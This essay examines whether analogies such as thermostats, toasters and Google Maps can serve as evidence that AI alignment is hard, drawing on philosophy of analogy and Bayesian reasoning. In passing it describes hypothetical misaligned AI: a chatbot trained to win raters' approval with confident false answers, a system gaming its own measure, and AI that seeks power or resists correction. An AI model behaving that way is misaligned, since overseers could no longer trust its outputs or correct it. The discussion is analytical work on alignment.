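# Can analogies with everyday products and systems be evidence that AI alignment is hard?

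## What is being claimed when AI is compared with an everyday product?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about how hard the problem is. Much of the disagreement concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so people on both sides compare AI with familiar things, such as a toaster, a map app, a soft-drink company or an enchanted broom.

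Every such analogy has a source, the familiar thing, and a target, the AI system. The speaker points to something true of the source and suggests that it is also true of the target. How far the listener should accept this depends on which claim about AI the speaker is making, and on whether the comparison gives a reason to believe that claim or only explains it. Speakers often leave both unclear.

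### Training and misalignment

Programmers write most familiar software line by line. A spreadsheet shows a warning when someone divides by zero because a programmer thought of that case and wrote an instruction for it. Developers of a modern AI system instead write a learning procedure, which produces the system's behaviour. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it examples. For a chatbot, the examples are text and the task is to predict the next word. After each guess, the procedure shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess.

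A network that has learned only this is not very useful. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if a user asks such a model why the sky is blue, it may reply with a list of similar questions, because web pages often print questions in lists. Developers therefore train it further, first by having it imitate the kind of answers they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the procedure adjusts the network's numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

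Developers choose the training examples and the scores, and what Cotra calls a "black box search procedure" finds a setting of the system's parameters that does well on them. No one writes the finished system's aims into it. Very different settings can do equally well in training but produce different behavior in new situations.

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes a military drone that shoots a child, which its makers did not want. The drone may lack a skill, such as aiming or interpreting its camera images. Or all the soldiers in its training data may have worn hats while all the civilians were bareheaded, and the drone learned to target people in hats. It may then see and aim perfectly, but it will still shoot a child who is wearing a hat. The drone is misaligned only in this second case. Its makers could not have detected this from the training scores,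 because "shoot soldiers" and "shoot people in hats" pick out the same people in that data.

Most failures of household products are malfunctions. A kettle that will not boil has a broken part, and nobody would say that it is pursuing the wrong thing. With AI systems, it can be hard to tell from outside which kind of failure has occurred. The same essay counts chatbot "hallucinations", which are confident false statements, as misalignment, though a user might well attribute them to a lack of knowledge.

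### Five claims of different strength

Someone who says that AI may not do what people want could mean any of the following, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. **Misalignment can happen.** Some AI system, under some form of training, could end up pursuing something other than what its designers intended.
2. **Misalignment is likely under present training methods.** Developers who train systems in the way described above, without special precautions, will often get misaligned ones.
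3. **Misalignment is hard to correct.** Developers will struggle to notice the wrong aim, or to train it out once they have noticed.
4. **Misalignment worsens as systems grow more capable.** It becomes more common, more harmful or harder to detect.
5. **Misalignment ends in catastrophe.** Misaligned systems do damage on the scale of human extinction, or take control from people for good.

One real instance is enough to establish that misalignment can happen. The claims about likelihood, correction and growing capability need much more evidence, and they are most of what people mean when they call alignment hard. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make capable AI systems aligned and keep them aligned. One of these claims can be true without the others. Misalignment could be common but easy to fix, like typing errors, or rare but nearly impossible to fix, so an argument that it is common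 doesn't establish whether developers can correct it.

The two sides disagree mostly here, in the middle of the list. In an essay on why AI will not do what people want by default, Benjamin Todd contrasts his view with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Todd reports that LeCun sees getting AI to follow instructions and uphold human values as an engineering challenge like any other. Someone with that view can accept that misalignment may happen, since things can go wrong in any engineering project. LeCun rejects the idea that this challenge is unusual and frightening.

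Getting from "alignment is hard" to catastrophe takes several more steps, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set them out one at a time. His argument has six premises about the world up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
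- There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- It is much harder to build aligned ones than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned ones seek power in ways that do great damage; he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth.
- This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

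The difficulty of alignment is one of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument. He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. His estimate for the whole argument was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent by May 2022. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance in this way would end up at about 26 per cent for the conclusion. So a person can agree that alignment is hard and still doubt that catastrophe will follow, for instance because they expect companies to hold back systems they cannot trust, or expect people to contain the damage.

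An analogy that suits one of the five claims may be irrelevant to another. Suppose someone mounts a thermostat directly above a radiator. It switches the boiler off whenever the air around its sensor reaches 20 degrees, which takes a few minutes, and the bedrooms stay cold all winter. The thermostat is working correctly, but it controls the temperature at its sensor, while the owner wants a warm house. This shows reasonably well that a working system can pursue something other than what people intended. When the owner notices the cold and moves the thermostat to another wall, the thermostat does nothing to prevent it. The example therefore gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, though it doesn't rule one out either.

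Carlsmith emphasizes that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. He worries about AI systems that would work against the people who wanted to stop them. A badly placed thermostat never does this, so on this point the analogy has nothing to carry over to AI.

### Illustration and evidence

An analogy that fits the claim may serve as either an illustration or evidence. An illustration explains the claim or makes it vivid, without giving a reason to believe it. Evidence is information that should change how probable one thinks the claim is. A doctor who tells a patient that the heart is a pump is illustrating what the heart does, but the doctor couldn't learn anything about that patient's heart by examining a pump. A toxicologist who finds that a new drug damages the livers of rats has some evidence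 that it will damage human livers, because the two organs process many chemicals in similar ways.

A fable is an invented story told to make a general point. It can illustrate that point very well, but it cannot be an observation, because its events never happened.

The usual definition of an analogy covers both prediction and explanation. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey of how people describe AI in debates about law and policy, quotes a definition of an analogy as a comparison with a "predictive or explanatory effect". Only prediction calls for evidence, but a listener can easily confuse the two. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which put more weight on measures like those of public health. The choice of word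 changed people's opinions even though neither word contained any information about crime. A change of mind after hearing an analogy is therefore a poor sign that the analogy was evidence.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who thinks people in this debate should rely much less on analogies, distinguishes three uses of them. A speaker may want to explain a concept to someone new to it, or to evoke a picture in the listener's head. A speaker may also offer the familiar case as an example from a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case is supposed to belong, to estimate how often something happens or to build a model of it.

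Explaining and picturing are both kinds of illustration. Illustration is useful, and in a subject this unfamiliar it may have to come first, because people can't weigh evidence about whether a machine will fail until they see how it could perform well and still go wrong. But a comparison could be evidence only if it uses the everyday product as a case in a reference class. Someone forecasting how late a new railway line will open, for example, can look up how late the last fifty lines opened and should adjust the forecast accordingly. Looking up only the five most notorious delays should not change the forecast much. Barnett requires anyone who argues from a reference class to search for all the relevant cases, including those that count against their conclusion.

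His mention of a model leaves room for another kind of argument. If a speaker can identify what caused a feature of the source and show that the same cause operates in AI systems, even a single case might be some evidence. This kind of argument depends much more on how similar the causes are than on the number of cases.

### The comparisons in circulation

The best-known reassuring comparison is with a toaster. In a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI "a computer program like any other" and said that people own and control it as they do any other technology. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, he wrote that AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

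An earlier and more careful comparison used Google Maps. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky observed that Google Maps plans routes far better than he does, yet it does not act to maximise a "utility", meaning a measure of how good the state of the world is. It ranks the possible routes and displays the result, and the driver decides. He suggested that much more powerful AI might work the same way.

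LeCun said in a talk reported by Fortune (2023) that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet in 1930, and engineers later made it extremely reliable.

The can opener comparison comes from Rob Wiblin, who does not find it convincing. While interviewing Cotra for 80,000 Hours, he guessed that people who are not troubled by AI at all must be thinking of something like a can opener or a toaster. He then admitted that this was a little silly and offered a fairer version, that they are thinking of a tool people designed to do what they want. Cotra gave Google Maps as an example. A ballpoint pen would also fit, as would any other product whose maker understands each part and that does nothing until someone uses it.

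Wiblin asked Cotra, who is among those worried about AI, whether humans have built other things without understanding how they work inside. She named the economy first, and then corporations. Corporations consist of people, she said, but they often end up pursuing things that are not any simple average of what those people want. Her example was the Coca-Cola Corporation. The oldest of these comparisons is probably the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the story to warn about a machine that works faster than people can follow, so that its makers "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

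These comparisons are among many. Maas counts 55 ways of describing AI, including as a product, a tool, a bureaucracy, an alien and a demon. He notes that the choice has practical consequences, since lawmakers who think of AI as a product will tend to turn to product-safety rules. Few people who use these comparisons say whether they mean to explain or to argue. Wiblin introduced the subject to Cotra as one of "mental pictures that people use in order to reason", which could be either. LeCun's turbojet appears to be a precedent, a past case that he expects the new one to follow. Wiener was more explicit and called his story of the broom a fable.

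## What makes a comparison more than a surface resemblance?

Every argument from a familiar thing to AI has the same form. The familiar thing resembles AI in some known ways and has a further feature, so AI plausibly has that feature too. Bad arguments fit this form as well as good ones do. Whales resemble fish in many ways, and fish breathe through gills, but whales do not. *The Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, lists this failure among several others, alongside some famous successes. In 1610, for instance, Galileo saw dark patches on the moon that moved like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and concluded correctly that the moon has mountains.

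Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling such arguments apart. The most influential ones start from a table that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse used in 1966. She listed the features of the source in one column and those of the target in the other, with matching features side by side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha fills in the table with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Earth is the source and Mars is the target. Both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth also supports life, so perhaps Mars does too.

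This table shows two kinds of relation. Relations across a row are likenesses, such as the match between Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Relations down a column connect features of the same thing, such as any link on Earth between having a moon and supporting life. Reid could list many likenesses but very few connections between features, because nobody in 1785 knew what life depends on.

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote about probability, had already named the entries. The positive analogy is the set of features the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that the target may or may not have. The feature the speaker wants to infer always belongs to the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer.

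### Why counting likenesses fails

One way to score such a table is to add up the rows. John Stuart Mill proposed something close to this in the nineteenth century. He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is about nine in ten.

Likenesses and differences are hard to count because properties do not come in units. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Wolfgang Pietsch asks how anyone could weigh a shared colour against a difference in size. A thermostat and a chatbot both run on electricity, come from companies, cost money and have an off switch, and this list could easily be extended. Mill's method of comparing the number of likenesses with the number of differences would make sense if the properties were drawn at random, but people who favour an analogy look for likenesses and its critics look for differences.

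Even a fair count of similarities would include some that don't matter. The philosopher Peter Achinstein illustrated this with swans and line segments. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has three logical properties: every swan matches itself, if one swan matches another then the other matches it, and if one swan matches a second that matches a third, it also matches the third. The relation "is congruent with", which for line segments means having the same length, has the same three properties. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length are too, because these logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

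A likeness of this kind is a surface similarity because it plays no part in producing the feature being inferred. The name is slightly misleading, since nobody could see this likeness by looking at a swan.

### Causes, structure and local facts

Hesse set two main conditions to exclude surface resemblances. Her causal condition requires that the relations among the source's properties be causal, and that there be no strong reason to deny that the same kinds of causes operate in the target. Her no-essential-difference condition rules out an analogy once people know that the target lacks one of the source's essential properties or causes. For a long time, physicists found it useful to treat heat as a fluid that flows from hot places to cold ones. They then found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, since it can turn into work and back. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids,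 so on Hesse's view this discovery ruled out the analogy.

Both conditions are on the right track, but critics have found cases where they fail. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Because pointed metal attracts electricity in the laboratory, he predicted that it would also attract lightning. His argument was good, but it fails Hesse's causal condition because he knew of no cause linking the twelve features to this attraction. Norton adds cases in which bad arguments meet the condition. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, so one might infer from fish that whales have gills, but whales have lungs. Sound waves and water waves do need air or water to carry them, but physicists wrongly inferred that light also needs a medium, the ether.

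Bartha concludes that a difference can be essential only relative to a particular inference. For example, a rectangle has two dimensions and a box has three, which sounds like an essential difference, yet mathematicians reason successfully from one to the other.

In the structure-mapping theory that psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983, the strength of a comparison depends mostly on how the matched features fit together, rather than on what they are. A match counts for more when it belongs to a large system of connected relations than when it stands alone. The comparison of an atom with the solar system does well by this standard because a pattern of relations carries over, even though a nucleus looks nothing like the sun.

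This standard can favour the wrong conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is bitterly cold today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more fully than ancient Mars. Gentner's principle therefore implies that the analogy supports life on Mars now more strongly than life there in the past. But cold makes life less likely, and a measure of structure alone doesn't account for whether a shared feature counts for or against the conclusion.

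Pietsch thinks that people have confused two uses of analogy. One is to provide a framework for thinking, as when James Clerk Maxwell borrowed the mathematics of heat flow to describe electricity. Such an analogy succeeds if the framework proves fruitful, and Gentner's theory suits it well. The other use is to make predictions, as when a researcher gives a drug to mice to find out whether it will cure people. These predictions turn out true or false, and Pietsch argues that only causal relations can support them.

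Bartha's own account, like Hesse's, focuses on the connections within each column, but it allows connections other than causes, such as a proof or a statistical correlation. He requires "prior association", which means the speaker must state clearly how the shared features are connected in the source to the feature being inferred. He also requires "potential for generalization", which means nothing known about the target would stop the same connection from holding there.

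*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) uses the example of a proof about rectangles. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* is a constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which is largest when *x* is half of *c*. Someone who guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length can check the guess against this proof. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed total length and a theorem about where a function is largest, and boxes have a counterpart for each of these. The proof doesn't depend on there being only two dimensions, so the difference in dimensions doesn't weaken the analogy.

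The features that the connection does depend on are critical. Bartha's test requires the target to share at least one of them and not be known to lack any. If the target is known to lack one, that is a critical difference, and it defeats the argument however many other similarities there are.

Sharing one critical feature is a weak requirement. This worried Kenny Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's 2010 book on the subject, until he reached a passage on used cars. Suppose a buyer has one car on her shortlist and knows that another matches it on some of the things she cares about, and she knows of no difference on the rest. The other car belongs on the shortlist too, although it may turn out to be a bad car. Similarly, an analogy that passes Bartha's test gives people a reason to investigate its conclusion, which is much less than a reason to believe it. Easwaran still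 has reservations, because Bartha relies on "good judgment" for some of the decisions about what counts as similar.

Norton thinks this gap will never close. Each set of rules needs more rules to cover the cases it misses, because, he thinks, no general rule makes analogies work. Instead, a particular fact true of both source and target justifies each inference. Galileo relied on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon as they do on Earth. He saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and grow until the edge reached them. Given the fact about shadows, these had to be high peaks catching the light early, and he used geometry to estimate that the tallest was about four miles high. On Norton's view, the way to resolve doubts about such an argument is to investigate the fact it relies on rather than refine a theory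 of analogy.

Norton supports this with a later analogy. In the 1930s, physicists began to compare the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid, which surface tension holds together. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed likenesses and differences in their textbook on nuclear physics and judged that the analogy was probably "only very superficial". They calculated what the comparison implied and checked it against measurements, rather than weighing one list against the other. It did badly on the energy levels of nuclei but gave a good account of when a heavy nucleus becomes unstable enough to split.

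### A thermostat in a warm hallway

The thermostat that hung above a radiator makes a better test case if it hangs in a hallway, where the fault is harder to notice. Suppose that the boiler warms every room equally and that an oven on the other side of the hallway wall adds 4 degrees to the hallway alone. With the dial at 20, the thermostat stops the boiler when the hallway reaches 20 degrees, which leaves the bedrooms at 16. The bedrooms fall short by exactly the 4 degrees that the oven adds to the hallway. A more accurate thermostat would hold the hallway closer to 20, but the bedrooms would be just as cold.

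Suppose the target of the analogy is a chatbot whose developers want true and useful answers and train it on scores from human raters. The raters cannot check every statement and tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

| | Source: thermostat in the hallway | Target: chatbot trained on raters' scores |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Warm bedrooms | True and useful answers |
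| What the corrections depend on | The temperature in the hallway | The raters' scores |
| Why the two come apart | The oven warms only the hallway | Raters reward confidence they cannot check |
| Where the behaviour comes from | An engineer chose a fixed rule | Training adjusted billions of numbers |
| What the system can do | Switch the boiler on or off | Produce any text, and perhaps search among plans |
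| What is being inferred | A steady reading and cold bedrooms | High scores and false answers |

The first three rows are the positive analogy and the next two are the negative analogy. The last row has the observed failure on the left and the conclusion on the right.

A process that corrects errors only in a measured quantity does not correct errors that the measurement misses. The hallway temperature is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, and nothing in the thermostat's circuit depends on the bedroom temperatures. This mechanism is a causal connection of the kind Hesse required, and it also serves as Bartha's prior association. The remaining question is whether either row of differences is critical.

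One version of the argument is that thermostats pursue their readings, so AI systems will pursue their scores. This depends on the thermostat's fixed rule. An engineer wired the thermostat to act on the hallway temperature, so there is no doubt about what it keeps steady. The finished chatbot has no known counterpart to that wiring, and its aim is much less certain. As with the drone and the hats, more than one aim could have done well in training, such as giving true answers or winning approval.

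The analogy still supports a more modest claim. The training procedure resembles the thermostat much more closely than the finished chatbot does, because programmers wrote it as a fixed rule that adjusts the network only in response to the scores. If the scores miss false statements, the procedure does nothing to remove them, just as the thermostat does nothing about the bedrooms. So training can produce a system that scores well but does not do what its developers want. The analogy does not show what such a system would pursue instead.

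Search is another difference, and it could make matters worse for the AI system. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. It can't warm its own sensor with a candle, and the size of its error depends on an oven that somebody else controls. A system that compares many possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected score might find an equivalent of the candle. No thermostat does this, so anyone who thinks that AI systems will needs evidence from somewhere else. Another difference may favour AI. A thermostat has no information about bedrooms, while a capable chatbot may understand very well what its developers meant. The comparison with a thermostat doesn't show whether the chatbot would act on that understanding.

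Of the five claims that people make about misalignment, the thermostat supports only the weakest, that it can happen. It doesn't show how likely misalignment is, which depends on how often scores and intentions differ, and many thermostats are well placed. The example slightly favours optimism about correcting misalignment, because the owner can turn the dial to 24 and the bedrooms will reach 20. This repair is imperfect, since the bedrooms will climb to 24 whenever the oven is off, but the owner will notice that too. Making the thermostat more accurate does not make the bedrooms any colder, so the example does not support the claim that the problem grows with capability, and it has no bearing on the claim about catastrophe.

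### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what counts as deep

In 2008 two bloggers argued over whether to trust comparisons like this. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* on 22 June. According to a summary reposted by the forum user MinibearRex (2012), he argued that studying one thing rarely helps people understand another unless the two are especially similar at a deep level.

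Yudkowsky developed this in a sequel, *Failure by Analogy* (2008), which mainly criticized the hope that a network of artificial neurons would be intelligent because it resembled a brain. He compared this to an alchemist who puts a yellow lemon glaze on a lump of lead and expects gold. Such a resemblance, he argued, does not guarantee the same behavior. The Wright brothers studied birds, but he was fairly confident that birds did not appear in their final calculations. A plane flies because its wings push air downward, and it would fly just as well if no bird had ever existed.

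He also warned that one internal difference can outweigh any number of similarities. Two computers that run the same program on the same data will produce the same output, but if a single bit of the data differs, the outputs may have nothing in common. He accepted that analogy sometimes works, as when a person who has crossed a river on a fallen log reasonably expects another log to work too. But he thought it less likely to work when the things compared are more complex, or when people understand less of what goes on inside them.

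Neural networks have since become the basis of modern AI, which makes them an awkward example for Yudkowsky, because people who followed this poor analogy got useful results. This doesn't refute his argument, since the networks' success may have nothing to do with their resemblance to brains.

Robin Hanson, an economist, replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. He gave the example of a hammer. How hard it hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil, whether to hold it up in a lightning storm depends on its length and conductivity, and how well it decorates a wall depends on its texture and colours. If a mask has similar texture and colours, the likeness is useful to a decorator but superficial to someone who wants to know how hard the two objects are to carry around. Hanson thought that a comparison fails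 when the features it uses are not relevant enough to the question. He compared the arrival of machine minds with earlier leaps such as farming and industry, and claimed that they were relevantly similar in terms of innovation and growth.

Yudkowsky asks people to explain what they expect from a machine without pointing to the thing it resembles. The thermostat comparison easily meets this standard for the training procedure, since one can describe how the procedure responds to scores without mentioning heating. It does not easily meet the standard for the finished chatbot. His warning about single differences applies there because nobody has explained the step from learned behaviour to pursuing a score.

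Hanson's account better explains why the same thermostat is useful for one claim and useless for the next. It can help show that a working process may miss what its owner wants, because it depends on a proxy and its simplicity doesn't matter to that claim. But when the question is whether a system will resist correction, the thermostat's simplicity is almost all that matters. Hanson doesn't give a way to find out which features are relevant to a question. For the thermostat, the only way was to look at how the two systems work inside, which is what Yudkowsky had told people to do.

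### If the mechanism is known, why mention the thermostat?

Yudkowsky's remark about birds leads to a more serious objection. Defending an analogy requires identifying the mechanism behind it and showing that this mechanism operates in the target case. The conclusion then follows from the mechanism, so the source case adds no further evidence.

The objection applies to a pattern of argument that Aristotle described. To show that it would be bad for the Athenians to fight their neighbours, the Thebans, he cited the Thebans' earlier war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, which had turned out badly. As Bartha notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who already accepts that fighting neighbours is bad can apply this directly to Athens and doesn't need the Phocian example. Norton readily accepts this result. He thinks that Earth was only a convenient example in Galileo's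 argument, and that Galileo could equally have used a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose catches the light first.

The objection succeeds against the thermostat. The conclusion follows without it, from a description of how developers train chatbots and the principle that a process leaves uncorrected whatever its measurement misses. The thermostat may help someone think of the principle, and it is a real example for anyone who doubts that a device in perfect working order can fail its owner. But once someone accepts the principle, more thermostat examples give them no further reason to believe anything about AI.

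Norton's account does not work everywhere, because people often argue by analogy before they know the mechanism. Bartha objects that they frequently establish the shared fact Norton requires only at the end of an inquiry. Some nineteenth-century physicists suspected that atoms emit light at particular frequencies for the same sort of reason that a tuning fork sounds particular notes, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so on Norton's account they had no warrant. The idea turned out to be wrong, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to investigate.

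Drug testing is the most useful case. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Nobody could have listed all the factors that determined its effects, which is normal in medicine. A main purpose of animal tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. A mouse is informative because its body runs the processes researchers don't know about as well as the ones they do.

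In a halfway case, a dealer might know that a used car's value depends entirely on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, but not know the formula. The dealer can then use one car's price to work out the price of any other car that matches it on all six. The general rule justifies this inference, but the dealer cannot make it without knowing the first car's price.

These replies defend analogies in which the speaker can learn something from the source that they don't already know as a principle. The thermostat doesn't qualify, because an engineer can draw its whole circuit on a sheet of paper, so it has no unknown workings that it might share with a neural network. A better source would be an everyday system that people have seen go wrong, don't fully understand, and have reason to think is subject to the same causes as AI.

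Pietsch starts from the idea that a predictive analogy holds when the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the prediction, and he stresses that whether they are irrelevant depends on the setting. For example, the position of the stars at a person's birth has no effect on their life, unless the person is superstitious and a fortune-teller frightens them into making the prophecy come true. A small AI system trained in the same way as a large one is closer to the laboratory mouse than any household device is, but anyone who reasons from the small system to the large one still has to show that size makes no difference to the result.

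## Can an analogy raise the probability that alignment is hard?

An analogy that meets Bartha's requirements deserves a hearing, but this leaves open how confident anyone should be in its conclusion.

Philosophers usually use probabilities to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. Bayesians represent how strongly a person believes a claim as a probability. Evidence confirms the claim if learning it should raise that probability, given everything the person knew before. Even a fact that moves someone from 20 per cent to 21 per cent confirms the claim in this sense, though in ordinary English "confirm" means something much stronger.

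The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem gives:

*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not-*H* | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not-*H*)] × [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not-*H*)]

Here *P*(*H* | *E*) means the probability of *H* for someone who has learned *E*. The left-hand side is the new odds, and the last bracket is the old odds, which Bayesians call the prior odds. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

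In an invented example, a civil servant starts with odds of 1 to 4 that alignment is hard. She thinks that if it is hard, this is partly because things people build to meet a measurable target tend to miss what people wanted, so everyday products should often fail in the same way. She therefore gives a product a 0.6 probability of failing this way if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is not. She picks one product at random from a long list, looks into it and finds that it failed this way. That result is twice as likely if alignment is hard (0.6 / 0.3 = 2), so her odds double to 2 to 4, and her probability rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent.

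If the product had worked well, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.7 and her probability would have dropped to 12.5 per cent. Before she looks, she should expect a failure with probability 0.36. The average of her two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly the 20 per cent she started with, so the draw could not have raised her confidence unless it could also have lowered it.

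### Why hearing an analogy is different

People who compare AI with a product don't usually draw the product from a list, and they seldom tell their listeners anything new about it. Everyone in the debate knew about thermostats and soft-drink companies before anyone compared them with AI. If a person already knows a fact, her current probability should already take account of it, and adding it again changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it's unclear what the evidence would be, since an analogy is a pattern of similarities and differences that may not fit into a single statement *E*.

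People also often use analogies to introduce hypotheses nobody has considered before, which makes Bayes' theorem hard to apply. The theorem is a rule for updating a probability, so a person needs one to start with. For a claim about machines far more capable than any that exist, one person might start at 1 per cent and another at 90, and there may be no track record to show which of them is unreasonable.

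The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that anyone who raises their confidence by a rule separate from Bayes' theorem can be sure of losing money. This would apply to a rule that people should become more confident whenever they hear a good analogy. Suppose the civil servant knows that a colleague will remind her tomorrow of the badly placed thermostat, which she has known about for years, and that her rule will then raise her probability that alignment is hard from 20 per cent to 33. Today she thinks 20 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if alignment turns out to be hard. A bookmaker buys one from her at that price and sells it back to her tomorrow for 33 pence, which she will then think is fair. She has lost 13 pence whether or not alignment is hard. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The bookmaker can't do the same with the random draw, because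 nobody knows beforehand whether it will raise or lower her probability.

### Worth investigating, or probable?

One response is that analogies should help set the prior odds. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that evidence can make a hypothesis the favourite only if the hypothesis starts with a high enough probability, and he thought analogy was one of the main ways to show that it does. Charles Darwin described his own argument in much this way in a letter of 1860. He wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew about the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether natural selection could explain a large number of facts, and he relied on those facts for most of his case.

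This response avoids the problem of old evidence because it doesn't require the analogy to confirm anything. But it applies only to hypotheses that are new to the person considering them. Misalignment was a fairly new idea when Wiener told the story of the broom, and it is still new to many people. Researchers who have argued about it for years already have a prior, and another analogy of this kind gives them no reason to replace it.

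A hypothesis can be worth taking seriously without being probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of calling a hypothesis plausible. It can mean that the hypothesis has a certain degree of probability, as it did for Mill, or only that the hypothesis has passed a first screening and is worth investigating. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noticed that a charged hollow sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter has no gravity inside it. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. Many other laws were compatible with what was then known, and the analogy gave a reason to test this one without assigning it a probability.

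A doctor who thinks a patient has a 1 per cent chance of having a fatal but treatable disease will order a scan, even though she expects it to find nothing. In the same way, someone could think alignment is probably easy and still want people to study whether it is hard.

People usually use everyday analogies about AI to show that something is worth investigating, and they rarely attach a probability to the conclusion or say how often products like the ones they cite go wrong. When Cotra mentioned the Coca-Cola Corporation, she needed only one example of something people had built without understanding it. Andreessen needed more from his toaster comparison, because he used it to dismiss the danger. To show that a serious possibility is not worth investigating, he would have to show that it is very improbable.

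Some Bayesians go further and allow people to revise their priors later, with no new evidence and no fixed rule. Archaeologists seem to do this when they return to old finds with a new comparison in mind, which Alison Wylie calls "mobilizing old data as new evidence". Someone thinking about AI could also reasonably revise her priors this way. She might have known for years how thermostats work and how developers train chatbots without noticing that thermostats and training both correct only what they measure. The problem of old evidence assumes that people have already noticed everything that follows from what they know, which no one has.

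Without a rule, her revisions are also harder for a bookmaker to exploit, but there is no standard for how far she should move. One listener might go from 20 per cent to 25 and another from 20 to 60, and neither would be mistaken under this approach. It also provides no way to distinguish a listener who has noticed a real connection from one swayed by a vivid picture, as the word "beast" swayed people's views about crime.

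### Dumb holes and black holes

The problem of old evidence disappears if someone observes the source, because the observation can provide new evidence. Nobody can ask the makers of ancient Moche pots in Peru why they marked the necks, but we can observe potters there today, who mark their pots to identify them in a shared kiln. Philosophers have argued about this kind of inference most thoroughly in a case from physics, where experimenters study flowing fluids hoping to learn about black holes.

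Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off a faint glow of heat, now called Hawking radiation. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, this radiation would have a temperature about a hundred million times lower than that of the microwave radiation that fills space. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, the philosopher Karim Thébault (2016) concludes that testing Hawking's prediction directly is effectively impossible.

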